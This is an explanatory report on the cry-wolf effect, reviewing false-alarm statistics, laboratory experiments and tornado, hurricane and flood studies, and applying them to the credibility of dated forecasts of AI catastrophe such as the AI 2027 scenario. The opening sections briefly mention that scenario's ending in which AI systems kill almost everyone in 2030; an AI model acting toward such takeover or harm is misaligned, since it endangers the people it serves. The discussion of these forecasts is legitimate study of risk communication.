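# The cry-wolf effect and the credibility of dated predictions of AI catastrophe

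## What a warning, a false alarm and a dated forecast are

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people less likely to trust later warnings or act on them. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who raised so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody came when a real one arrived. Researchers have looked for the effect mainly among people who live with tornadoes, hurricanes and floods, where official warnings are common and many turn out to be false alarms. There is now concern that false alarms could also reduce trust in forecasts that AI will surpass humans, and perhaps kill them, around a particular year.

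The best-known case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes how AI systems might automate programming, then AI research itself, and then far surpass human ability, nearly all of it during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a slowdown of a few months prevents that. Many people will judge the scenario when 2027 ends, and if the year is quiet, some of them will conclude that they can ignore its authors, or anyone who warns about AI. One of the authors, replying to *comments on ai 2027*, a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sympathised with the concern that "we will lose a bunch of credibility" if AI could not outperform human programmers by 2027.

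In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Whether the team should lose trust if 2027 passes quietly depends on what kind of statement it made. The scenario's title alone doesn't settle that, since the catastrophe it describes happens in 2030.

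Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines superintelligence in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI does AI research that makes it more capable, which lets it do the research faster. In *AI 2027*, the loop takes about a year to get from automated programming to superintelligence, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026).

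### Four outcomes, and two numbers that people confuse

A warning system either issues a warning or doesn't, and the event either happens or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes how the US National Weather Service grades its forecasters on these outcomes. The table uses invented counts for a service that makes one decision a day for about 27 years.

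| | The event comes | Nothing comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit (25) | False alarm (75) |
| **No warning** | Miss (10) | Correct silence (9,925) |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. Here the service gave 100 warnings and nothing followed 75 of them, so the ratio is 75%. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) gives about the same figure for American tornado warnings. The false alarm rate is the share of days on which nothing happened that had a warning. There were 10,000 days on which nothing happened, and 75 of them had a warning, so the rate is 0.75%. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a lesson for weather forecasters, compares the rate to false positives on a medical test.

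Specialists also confuse the two. Barnes and colleagues published a *Corrigendum* (2009) because they had written "rate" instead of "ratio" in an earlier paper. They then checked 26 articles that used these terms in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007, and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

A person who hears a siren experiences the false alarm ratio, while an engineer may be looking at the false alarm rate, and for rare events the two can differ greatly. The imaginary service performs reasonably well, catching 25 of 35 events (71%) and raising false alarms on fewer than one quiet day in a hundred. Three in four of its warnings are still false, because quiet days outnumber eventful ones by nearly 300 to one. If the event were ten times as common and the service equally skilful, the service would have 250 hits and the same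 75 false alarms, and the ratio would drop to 23%. A high false alarm ratio can therefore reflect the rarity of the danger as much as the carelessness of whoever gives the warning.

A service can also improve its ratio by issuing fewer warnings. If it never warns, it raises no false alarms but misses all 35 events. EUMeTrain therefore tells forecasters to read the ratio together with the share of events detected.

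All of this requires an agreed rule for when the event has happened. The Weather Service counts a warning as false unless a tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force, so a tornado that touches down in the next county or ten minutes after the warning expires does not count. Lim and colleagues add that a warning also counts as false when officials cannot confirm whether there was a tornado. The public does not use this rule, and nobody tells people when a false alarm has occurred. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm, some meant any weather that failed to turn out as predicted, some meant a siren that had gone off by accident, and some meant a tornado that had spared their own property.

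A dated forecast of AGI has the same problem, but worse. If AGI arrived in March 2028, a strict grader would mark a forecast of 2027 as false, but someone who had used it to prepare probably would not.

### Believing, trusting and acting

A person can believe a warning, trust its source and act on it, but none of these guarantees the others. Someone may fully trust the forecaster but stay put because they have no car, while someone else may think the siren is usually wrong but go down to the cellar anyway because it takes five minutes. Here, credibility means how competent and honest an audience thinks a source is, whether or not it acts on what the source says. Warning fatigue means that people respond less because there have been so many warnings, or such long ones, whether or not they were accurate.

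Studies of the cry-wolf effect measure different things from this list, which is one reason their results seem to conflict. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. The real false alarm ratio in a county helped to predict whether people took protective action, but not how frequent they thought false alarms were. Lim and colleagues surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and also found no link between the real ratio and the perceived one. But they found that the real ratio did not predict action either, and that people who thought false alarms were frequent were *more* likely to take shelter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) counts deaths and injuries, which reflect behaviour only indirectly, since people also die in tornadoes for reasons unrelated to whether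 they heeded the warning.

A finding that people still take cover after many false alarms does not show that they still think well of the forecaster. People may also think well of a forecaster without acting on the warnings. That matters for AI, where "action" mostly means laws, budgets and company decisions, and where hardly anyone can take cover on their own.

### Four kinds of dated statement

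People who attach a year to advanced AI may be setting a deadline for action, making a flat prediction, giving a probability that it will arrive by then, or describing a scenario. What counts as failure differs considerably among these.

A deadline for action is the time by which somebody must do something, as in "Governments must agree on limits by the end of 2027, or it will be too late." It gives no date for the disaster itself, so a quiet January 2028 is no evidence against it. The deadline was wrong if acting later still works, or if nobody acts and the harm never comes, and either may take years to find out. Lifland and colleagues come close to this form when they write that, if AI that can replace human researchers is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced systems. Their reason is that companies are not on track to make such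 an AI safe before using it to build its successors.

"AGI will exist by the end of 2027", stated without a probability, is a flat prediction. It fails if AGI does not exist by then. Even a flat prediction can be hard to judge in practice. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noted that it was unclear how likely the AI company Anthropic thought its forecast was. A phrase such as "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but the company had not given a number. It could also take time to decide whether the forecast had come true if the most capable systems stayed inside the company and outsiders had only public evidence.

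A dated forecast can state the probability that an event will happen by a given date. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a demanding version of AGI, would arrive before 2028. No single outcome can refute a figure like that, because a 35% chance that such AI arrives by then is also a 65% chance that it does not. Brenda Mackie argues more generally in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, that a sound warning is not proved wrong when nothing happens, just as buying fire insurance is not proved wrong when the house does not burn down.

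The comparison is fair for a warning that stated a risk, but not for a flat prediction that something would happen. Even for stated risks, repetition limits how long it can excuse a forecaster. About half of the things a forecaster calls 50% likely should happen. If someone announces a 50% chance of catastrophe every year for ten years and none occurs, their own forecasts implied about a one-in-a-thousand chance of that outcome. A forecast's conditions also affect whether it can be graded. One that assumed no slowdown in AI lapses if governments or companies deliberately slow it down in 2027.

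### The most likely year and the middle year

Forecasters seldom publish a probability for each year. They usually give one year, and which one depends on how they summarize the probabilities. The modal year is the most likely one. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

A forecaster might put 20% on AGI arriving in 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029, 8% on 2030, and the remaining 47% on later years or never. The mode is 2027, because no other single year has a higher probability. The cumulative probability is 20% by the end of 2027, 35% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030, so the median is 2030. The median is later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could easily take decades. One author of *AI 2027*, replying on LessWrong in 2025, gave a median later than 2027 and left a 10% chance that superhuman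 programming would come after 2050.

This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. *AI 2027* was a similar case. In November 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In the LessWrong exchange, one of them put each author's chance of superhuman programming by 2027 at 20% or more, and Kokotajlo's at close to 50%.

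AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year with newer median figures and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years. The shift looks a year longer if it is measured from the 2027 in the scenario's title. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

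The critic on LessWrong drew a harsher conclusion from the same gap. If the authors think the danger will probably arrive after 2027, then by their own beliefs their warning "will be falsified immediately before it is needed". Strictly, if the danger did not arrive in 2027, that would falsify only a flat prediction, which they did not make. But the objection is much harder to dismiss as a forecast of how the public will react, because a title leaves out the median estimate.

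### What a scenario commits its authors to

A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could go, and the detail makes it improbable as a whole. Ten independent details, each 80% likely, have only an 11% chance of all being right. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, but that many of the details were individually unlikely. For example, the team had to choose a specific goal for their fictional AI, and he recalled the odds of that goal as perhaps 10% or 20%.

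He also pointed out that a story built by choosing the most likely next step each month is smoother than the future is likely to be. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very strange, the writer will leave it out every time, even though the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%.

A scenario can still be criticized. Kokotajlo and colleagues called AI 2027 a "best guess", said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and wrote that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Scott Alexander, a co-author, was less committal in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which events move faster than in about four futures out of five. On that reading, events will probably move more slowly than the scenario describes.

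A scenario should be judged on its main claims about how fast things move, in what order, and what causes what, so a wrong detail does not make it a failure. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) began grading their own scenario this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. A scenario can run late and still be right about the direction, but it fails if events do not follow the predicted sequence, for example if AI takes over most programming and AI research does not speed up.

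## The cry-wolf effect in controlled experiments

A fall in response to warnings counts as a cry-wolf effect only if earlier false alarms caused it. People ignore warnings for many other reasons, and outside a laboratory several usually operate at once. An experimenter can give some people more false alarms than others, keep the danger the same for everyone, and see whether those who had more false alarms respond less. These experiments do find a cry-wolf effect, but it is usually modest.

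### Cry-wolf effect, fatigue and complacency

People may stop responding to warnings because earlier ones were false, which is the cry-wolf effect, or because there have been too many, which is warning fatigue. If people stop listening to a siren that sounds every day and is always right, the cause is warning fatigue, because the siren has never raised a false alarm. Residents who ignore a siren because it sounded twice in the past ten years, both times for nothing, are showing a cry-wolf effect, since two warnings in a decade are too few to tire anyone.

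Complacency, the belief that one is safe, can develop without any prior warnings. *Crying Wolf* (Mackie, 2011) cites the disaster researcher Thomas Drabek's observation that people whose area has not flooded in their lifetime take this as evidence that it never will. Such people might ignore the first flood warning they ever receive, even from a forecaster with a perfect record.

Alarm fatigue occurs in hospital wards when patient monitors sound so often, and so often without good reason, that staff respond slowly or stop responding. It combines the effects of frequent alarms and false ones, and workload adds to both because a nurse attending to one patient cannot check on another. Unlike a resident who hears a hurricane warning, a nurse can find out within a minute whether an alarm was real.

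Fatigue and the cry-wolf effect should respond to different remedies. Harvey (2020) reasons in *Behavioral Fatigue* that if people tire of a behaviour as a muscle tires, they should feel exhausted, recover after a break, and need a longer break after a greater effort. He describes the cry-wolf effect as a more rational calculation. Each false alarm lowers people's estimate of how likely the danger is when a warning comes, until acting on the warning no longer seems worthwhile. A quiet month might therefore restore attention to a siren that sounds every day, but it would not help one that had been wrong twice, which would need to be right to regain people's trust.

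Many writers on disasters conflate these ideas. Mackie found one who saw little evidence for warning fatigue but wrote in the same paper that repeated cyclone warnings can lead to inattention, complacency and desensitisation. Mackie's own doctoral research, *Warning Fatigue* (2013), surveyed Australians living with the risk of bushfires and also defined fatigue broadly. Its measure combined over-warning, the only part that is fatigue in the narrow sense, with four others: trust and credibility, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness.

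### The dispute over behavioural fatigue

In March 2020 the British government delayed a lockdown against Covid-19, partly because its advisers feared that people would tire of restrictions just as infections peaked. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives. On 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence that this "behavioural fatigue" existed. Three days earlier, the government's scientific advisory group had recorded in its minutes that the evidence that people find quarantine harder over time was "not strong but the effect is intuitive".

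Harvey, who signed the letter, looked for better evidence in studies of earlier epidemics. Researchers in Hong Kong had surveyed residents 13 times during the 2009 influenza pandemic and found that social distancing declined. But people had become less worried about infection, which could explain the decline without any fatigue. They also kept up hygiene measures such as face masks. In Canada, some people who had spent ten days in quarantine during the 2003 SARS outbreak stayed in longer than they had to, the opposite of what we would expect if they were fatigued.

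He concluded that behavioural fatigue is not a real phenomenon, and that officials had either believed a piece of folk psychology or invented an excuse. His evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because by his own account the direct evidence is too thin to settle the matter. His strict definition also excludes people who grow irritated with rules, miss their friends or come to think that the risk has fallen. Officials deciding when to impose a lockdown would need to plan for all of these people, whether or not their behaviour is called fatigue.

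Mackie's research gives mixed support to the other side. *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, a summary from Bushfire CRC, the Australian research centre that funded her, reports that fatigue reduced people's attention to bushfire warnings. But fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell, even though people had heard more official warnings by the end. Mackie suspected that media stories during the winter had tired people before the official warnings began. People may also have paid more attention once fires became a present danger.

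### Threatened shocks and unreliable alarms

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) described a long series of experiments in which he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. If the cancellation had made the warning less credible, the volunteers would react less to the second threat. He looked at how afraid they were and whether they did anything to protect themselves.

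False alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour, and Breznitz wanted to know whether one could change without the other. In the standard version of the experiment, volunteers received three successive warnings before the shock was due and had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. They had therefore decided before fear had much time to build, and what they felt afterwards could not have influenced the choice. Breznitz suspected that the relationship between fear and behaviour depended mainly on when people decided, so in his next experiment he used instructions to control the timing.

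He also varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the shock, and tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused a false alarm. Later work offers some support for such explanations. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research that links being able to recognise the cause of a false alarm with greater tolerance of false alarms. University College London's Warning Research Centre recommends explaining the cause in *False Alarms and Near Misses*. Explaining how a system works in general may help less. When LeClerc told some volunteers how a computer had arrived at its advice, they did not trust it any more than the others did.

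Breznitz's volunteers faced a single frightening event. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, instead interrupted 138 students with repeated alarms while they worked on a task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of them. The rest answered all or none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed the response rates only modestly.

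The matching suggests that the students had learned how reliable the alarms were, but matching is a poor way to use that knowledge. Someone who cannot tell real alarms from false ones and answers a random quarter of them will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies. If emergencies are serious and answering takes little effort, it is better to answer every alarm, even when most are false.

An alarm that people partly ignore can still be better than none. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) cite driving-simulator studies in which warnings with a false alarm rate above 20% made drivers brake sooner than they did with no warnings.

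### Salting a town's roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested for the effect in weather advice. In their experiment, 354 University of Washington students each ran an imaginary company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 simulated nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spread salt. Salting cost $1,000 in play money. If they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. It therefore made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more, because a 20% chance of losing $5,000 costs $1,000 on average.

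Most participants also had a computer aid that recommended whether to salt. The researchers varied the number of false alarms by changing the minimum chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salt. This threshold was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Every group had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights. The results in the table come from LeClerc's thesis, with the number of misses calculated from his counts. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6. Compliance compares participants' choices with those of people who had no aid, and 1.00 means that the advice made no difference.

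| Aid's threshold | Times it advised salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Misses | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| **20%** | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| **30%** | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| **40%** | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, which is the cry-wolf pattern, but the total rise was less than half a point. Compliance, however, was significantly higher in the two middle groups than in either outer group.

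The participants with the most cautious aid may have ignored it because it was so often wrong, or because it recommended salt on 56 nights out of 60, and advice that almost never changes is not much help. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the groups with more false alarms also had more warnings overall.

The aid with the 40% threshold had the fewest false alarms, and people trusted it as much as any other, but it had no influence on their decisions. LeClerc suspects that its 11 misses discouraged people from following it. They may also have noticed that its advice was bad, since it recommended not salting on a night with a 30% chance of freezing. Someone who always followed this aid would have ended the game with nothing, while always following the aid with the 20% threshold would have left them with $15,000, the best result of the four, even though 64% of that aid's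 recommendations to salt were false alarms. Trust was slightly higher in the group with the 40% threshold than in the group with the 20% threshold.

Some participants saw the probability of freezing along with the advice. Among those whose aid used the 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions by an average of about $59 a night. Their trust also rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though the difference could be due to chance. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30%, which cut the false alarm ratio from 64% to 60%, had no significant effect on compliance, decision quality or trust.

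The cry-wolf pattern persisted among people who saw probabilities. Their average trust was 2.38 in the group with the most false alarms and 2.94 in the group with the fewest. LeClerc and Joslyn were cautious in describing the effect. In remarks quoted in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed weather warnings.

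### Paying for protection against a bad season

In the salting game, the groups with fewer false alarms had more misses. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) varied one without changing the other in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. In July 2020 they recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom to play an online game of ten rounds, each representing a season. Players began every season with 500 points, worth £5. An unprotected player lost all 500 if the season turned out to be extreme, with droughts or floods for example. Before each season, players saw a forecast that gave the probability of extreme conditions and included a warning if that probability was 60% or higher.

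Players then stated the most they would pay for full protection, from 0 to 500 points. After the tenth season, the computer picked one season to count for real money and drew a price for protection at random. Players who had offered at least that much in that season bought protection at the drawn price, and the others went without. An offer affected whether a player bought protection but not the price, so players did best by stating what protection was worth to them. This method can also detect a slight loss of confidence that a yes-or-no choice might miss.

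For the first nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts. These still produced false alarms in about 14% of seasons, because a season with a 70% chance of being extreme still has a 30% chance of being normal. A second group saw forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, so that a season with a true risk of 15% came with a stated risk of 60% and a warning. This group had false alarms in about 47% of seasons, and the researchers adjusted its other forecasts to keep misses at 14%. The false alarm ratio, or the share of warnings that were false, was about 28% in the accurate group and 57% in the second. A third group saw forecasts that often understated the risk, and had misses in about 47% of seasons and false alarms in 14%.

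In the tenth season everyone saw an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups must have come from what they had experienced before.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 330 | 170 |
| **Many false alarms** | 305 | 170 |
| **Many misses** | 349 | 202 |

The cry-wolf effect is the gap between 330 and 305, about 8%. It is statistically significant but conventionally small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The probability in the forecast had a stronger influence. Players who had been through many false alarms still offered more when the stated risk was higher, and their offers rose almost as steeply as those of players who had seen accurate forecasts. When there was no warning, the two groups offered exactly the same amount.

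As in the salting game, the players who got more false alarms also got more warnings overall, in about 83% of seasons compared with 50% for the accurate group. Fatigue is a less plausible explanation here, because the whole game took only about ten minutes.

### Misses, and whether early errors last

Misses also damaged trust. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues measured trust after the final season and found it lower in both groups that received error-prone forecasts than in the group that received accurate ones. Yet the players who had suffered many misses offered more for protection than anyone else, whether or not they saw a warning, probably because experience had taught them that the forecasts understated the danger.

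Players in this group saw warnings in only about one season in six, and by the design of the game about four in five of those warnings were false. That is a higher false alarm ratio than in the group with many false alarms, yet these players responded more strongly to the final warning, so the share of false warnings cannot explain their response. In nine seasons, a typical player in this group saw one or two warnings, too few to learn much about the ratio, but went through about four extreme seasons without a warning. Once these players saw a warning, they also paid less attention to the stated probability, which would lead them to overspend when the risk was only moderate.

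LeClerc's finding that misses seemed to reduce compliance may not conflict with the British result, because compliance in his game included following advice *not* to salt, which was most of the advice from the aid with the 40% threshold. People who salted against that advice after a missed freeze would count as non-compliant, although they were doing what the British players did when they paid more for protection without a warning.

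Early errors may also do lasting damage to trust. Joslyn and LeClerc reported in 2012 that people who saw inaccurate forecasts at the start of an experiment did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. LeClerc's thesis describes this result in a 120-night version of the salting game, where trust did not recover if the half with larger forecast errors came first. People lost trust in the computer aid's advice even more easily. In the same set of experiments, about 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, and people followed its advice for an average of three nights before they stopped.

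Those forecast errors included both false alarms and misses. When Hembach-Stunden and colleagues examined the two separately, false alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers after the final warning about as much as false alarms in the last three did. Recent misses had a greater effect than early ones on what players did without a warning. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. The game also lasted only ten minutes, and the effect may not last a year.

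### What the laboratory leaves out

The stakes in these games were small. The British players could win or lose £5, and the American students played for course credit and a few dollars. Breznitz's volunteers were threatened with a shock, but only one. A person deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane has far more to lose from a mistake in either direction.

Players also learned at once whether a warning had been right, and nobody could dispute the answer because it depended only on whether the temperature had fallen below freezing. They could then adjust their next decision, up to 60 times in the salting game. Someone who hears that AGI is likely by 2027 waits years for one result, and people may then disagree about whether AGI has arrived. If the cry-wolf effect depends on learning from repeated errors, a single year without the predicted event should reduce trust in a forecaster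 less than a run of false alarms does in a game.

A false alarm could also damage credibility more in public than it did in the experiment. Each player decided alone and took advice from a computer, which had no reputation, no rivals and no apparent motive to exaggerate. People who warn the public in their own names have critics who will remind people of a failed date, and an audience that suspects them of seeking money or attention may treat a false alarm as proof.

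## False alarms in hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and air raids

People under a tornado warning have far more at stake than laboratory volunteers, and they might forgive a forecaster who errs on the side of caution. Researchers can't test this by giving some towns extra false alarms, so they compare people and places that have already had different numbers of them. Depending on the study, they measure what people say they would do next time, what people did last time, how many people died, or, in Ukraine, where people went according to phone location data.

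### What people say they would do

In 1996 officials ordered evacuations in North and South Carolina before Hurricane Bertha, and again before Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina and missed most of South Carolina. The geographers Dow and Cutter reported in 1998 that the two false alarms had not made South Carolinians less willing to evacuate, according to the summary in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms* (Barnes 2006). Residents considered many things besides an official order, and next time they would weigh their own circumstances and check several sources of weather information.

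Trainor and colleagues cite this result as evidence that there is no cry-wolf effect for hurricanes, but it was an easy test. There were only two false alarms, and both hurricanes did serious harm nearby. As Barnes points out, people can also follow a hurricane for days before it arrives. South Carolinians could see that the danger had been real and had passed close by. They might have felt differently after a fifth evacuation, or after a storm that faded at sea.

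Barnes put the question more directly to people living in or beside flood plains in Denver, where flash floods come with little notice. Of the roughly 400 who answered, 77% disagreed that one or even two false alarms or near misses would make them trust later warnings less, and 78% wanted more warnings even if more of them were false. Among those over 75, 93% wanted more warnings, compared with 67% of those aged 18 to 35. But only 16.5% of recipients returned the questionnaire, and they probably cared more about floods than those who didn't. Barnes also cautions that people may not do what they say they would.

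Barnes also cites earlier interviews with emergency managers. The managers said that false alarms did not reduce their own confidence, but they expected the public to lose confidence. People who issue warnings may therefore overestimate the damage that a false alarm does.

Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and got more ambivalent answers about tornadoes. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of the next warning, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Someone can take a warning seriously and still check it on television, but checking could be dangerous when a tornado is minutes away.

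Trust can fall even where people go on obeying warnings. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) measured trust separately in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. They found that false alarms reduced trust in the US National Weather Service, as did tornadoes that arrived without a warning. People with less trust said they would be less likely to respond to future warnings. That finding again depends on people's predictions of their own behavior, but the loss of trust is direct evidence that errors reduce a forecaster's credibility.

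### What people report having done

Trainor and colleagues asked about a real, recent warning, so the answers were less likely to reflect only good intentions. They telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. For each extra ten percentage points on a county's official false alarm ratio, the odds that a household had done anything to protect itself were about 18% lower. That would reduce a 50% chance of acting to 45%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

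The team urged caution about this result, with good reason. Everyone in a county had the same official ratio, so the finding depends on only 17 places, however many people the team interviewed. Any other difference between those places could have produced it. The researchers adjusted for age, family circumstances, emergency plans and the number of tornadoes in the county, but not for how violent each storm was.

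Lim and colleagues found no such decline. Their standard errors imply that ten extra points on the official ratio changed the odds of acting by between a 3% fall and a 15% rise in one pair of surveys, and between a 6% fall and a 13% rise in the other. Both ranges exclude a fall of 18%, so the disagreement is more than statistical noise. It could still reflect the region, where official ratios averaged 87–88% and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If people stop responding as the ratio climbs from 50% to 75%, a survey of places mostly well above 75% could fail to show the decline.

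For floods, the clearest evidence of a cry-wolf effect in reported behaviour comes from Kyushu, the rainiest region of Japan, where flood warnings are frequent. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues surveyed 997 residents there (*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, *Journal of the Meteorological Society of Japan*, 2026). People who thought a larger share of warnings were false were less likely to evacuate. The link was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood failed to arrive.

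Japanese speakers call a false alarm a *karaburi*, a swing that misses the ball in baseball. Watanabe and colleagues suggest building on that relief by calling it a *suburi*, a practice swing, instead. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it in the survey. People who feel relieved after a false alarm may be more willing to evacuate for other reasons, such as trust in the weather agency, which a new word would not necessarily change.

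*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) reports a similar survey of 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, who had been under a heavy rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023. The researchers compared people who had thought false alarms were common with otherwise similar people who had not, and found no significant difference in any protective action. Their sample was less than half the size of the one in Kyushu, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also counted many kinds of action, some of which, such as checking a river level on a phone, people may take even if they doubt a warning too much to leave home.

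### Deaths, injuries and damage

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter used casualty records, which do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, to test whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in areas with higher official false alarm ratios. After controlling for other influences, including the tornado's strength and how far in advance the warning came, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They calculated the ratio over several different areas and periods and found the effect each time.

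The two economists also estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%. Fewer false alarms saved about as many lives as longer advance notice did. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, because the extra false alarms would cancel the gain. Lim and colleagues, who found no clear sign of complacency, instead advise forecasters who are undecided about a warning to issue it.

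Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2026), in *Does flood early warning performance affect flood damage?*, found a similar pattern in Japan's 2018 floods. Municipalities with higher false alarm ratios had more deaths, more injuries and greater economic losses. Past floods that arrived without warning made no clear difference to any of these. That is a little surprising, because missed warnings clearly changed how people behaved in laboratory games, and in Ripberger's tornado study they reduced trust.

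The link between false alarms and casualties may have another cause. Forecasters may raise more false alarms in places where storms are hard to predict or rivers rise very fast, and people in those places may be more likely to die whether or not they trust the forecaster. Simmons and Sutter could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

### False alarms on record and in memory

Any loss of trust should depend on how many false alarms people think they have had, and people seem to have little idea of the official figure. Respondents in the south-eastern United States put false alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, less than half the official ratio for their counties. In the earlier telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of all warnings had been false in most of those areas. In Kyushu, too, the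 official ratio had no significant relationship with the perceived one.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Both American teams asked how *frequent* false alarms were, rather than what share of warnings were false. The counties in the south-eastern survey had an average of about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years, of which about 11 were false. A resident could know that most warnings were false and still reasonably call two false alarms a year infrequent.

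Residents and officials also disagree about near misses. Until October 2007 the Weather Service issued tornado warnings for whole counties, and a warning counted as correct for everyone in the county if a tornado touched down anywhere in it. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings between 1996 and 2004. Many of them were a safe distance from the storm and would have seen nothing unusual. The Service then began drawing warnings around individual storms, which was expected to shrink the warned area by 70–75%. Smaller areas spare many people a needless warning, but they also make it more likely that a tornado will touch down just outside the line. Officially that is a false alarm, but residents who see the damage nearby may consider the warning a good forecast.

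Many people do make allowances of this kind. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about a threat that then weakened or changed direction. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. In Kyushu, most people counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level, overflowed or broke through a levee, even if their own homes stayed dry. They would presumably be less forgiving if the weather had stayed fine, but an official ratio treats the two cases as equal.

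*Thinking Outside the Polygon* reports on surveys taken after two tornado outbreaks in Oklahoma in 2016. It was surprisingly common for people to believe they had received a warning when forecasters had issued none for their area. Television broadcasts and sirens reach people far outside the warned area. When nothing happens, these people may blame the forecaster for a false alarm that appears in no official record.

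People who trusted their local weather providers also thought false alarms were rarer, even after Trainor and colleagues controlled for the official false alarm ratio. False alarms may have eroded trust, but it is equally possible that people who like a forecaster forgive or forget the mistakes. If so, a false alarm hurts a distrusted source more than a trusted one.

### Why the studies disagree

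The table separates studies that used official false alarm ratios from those that asked people for their impressions.

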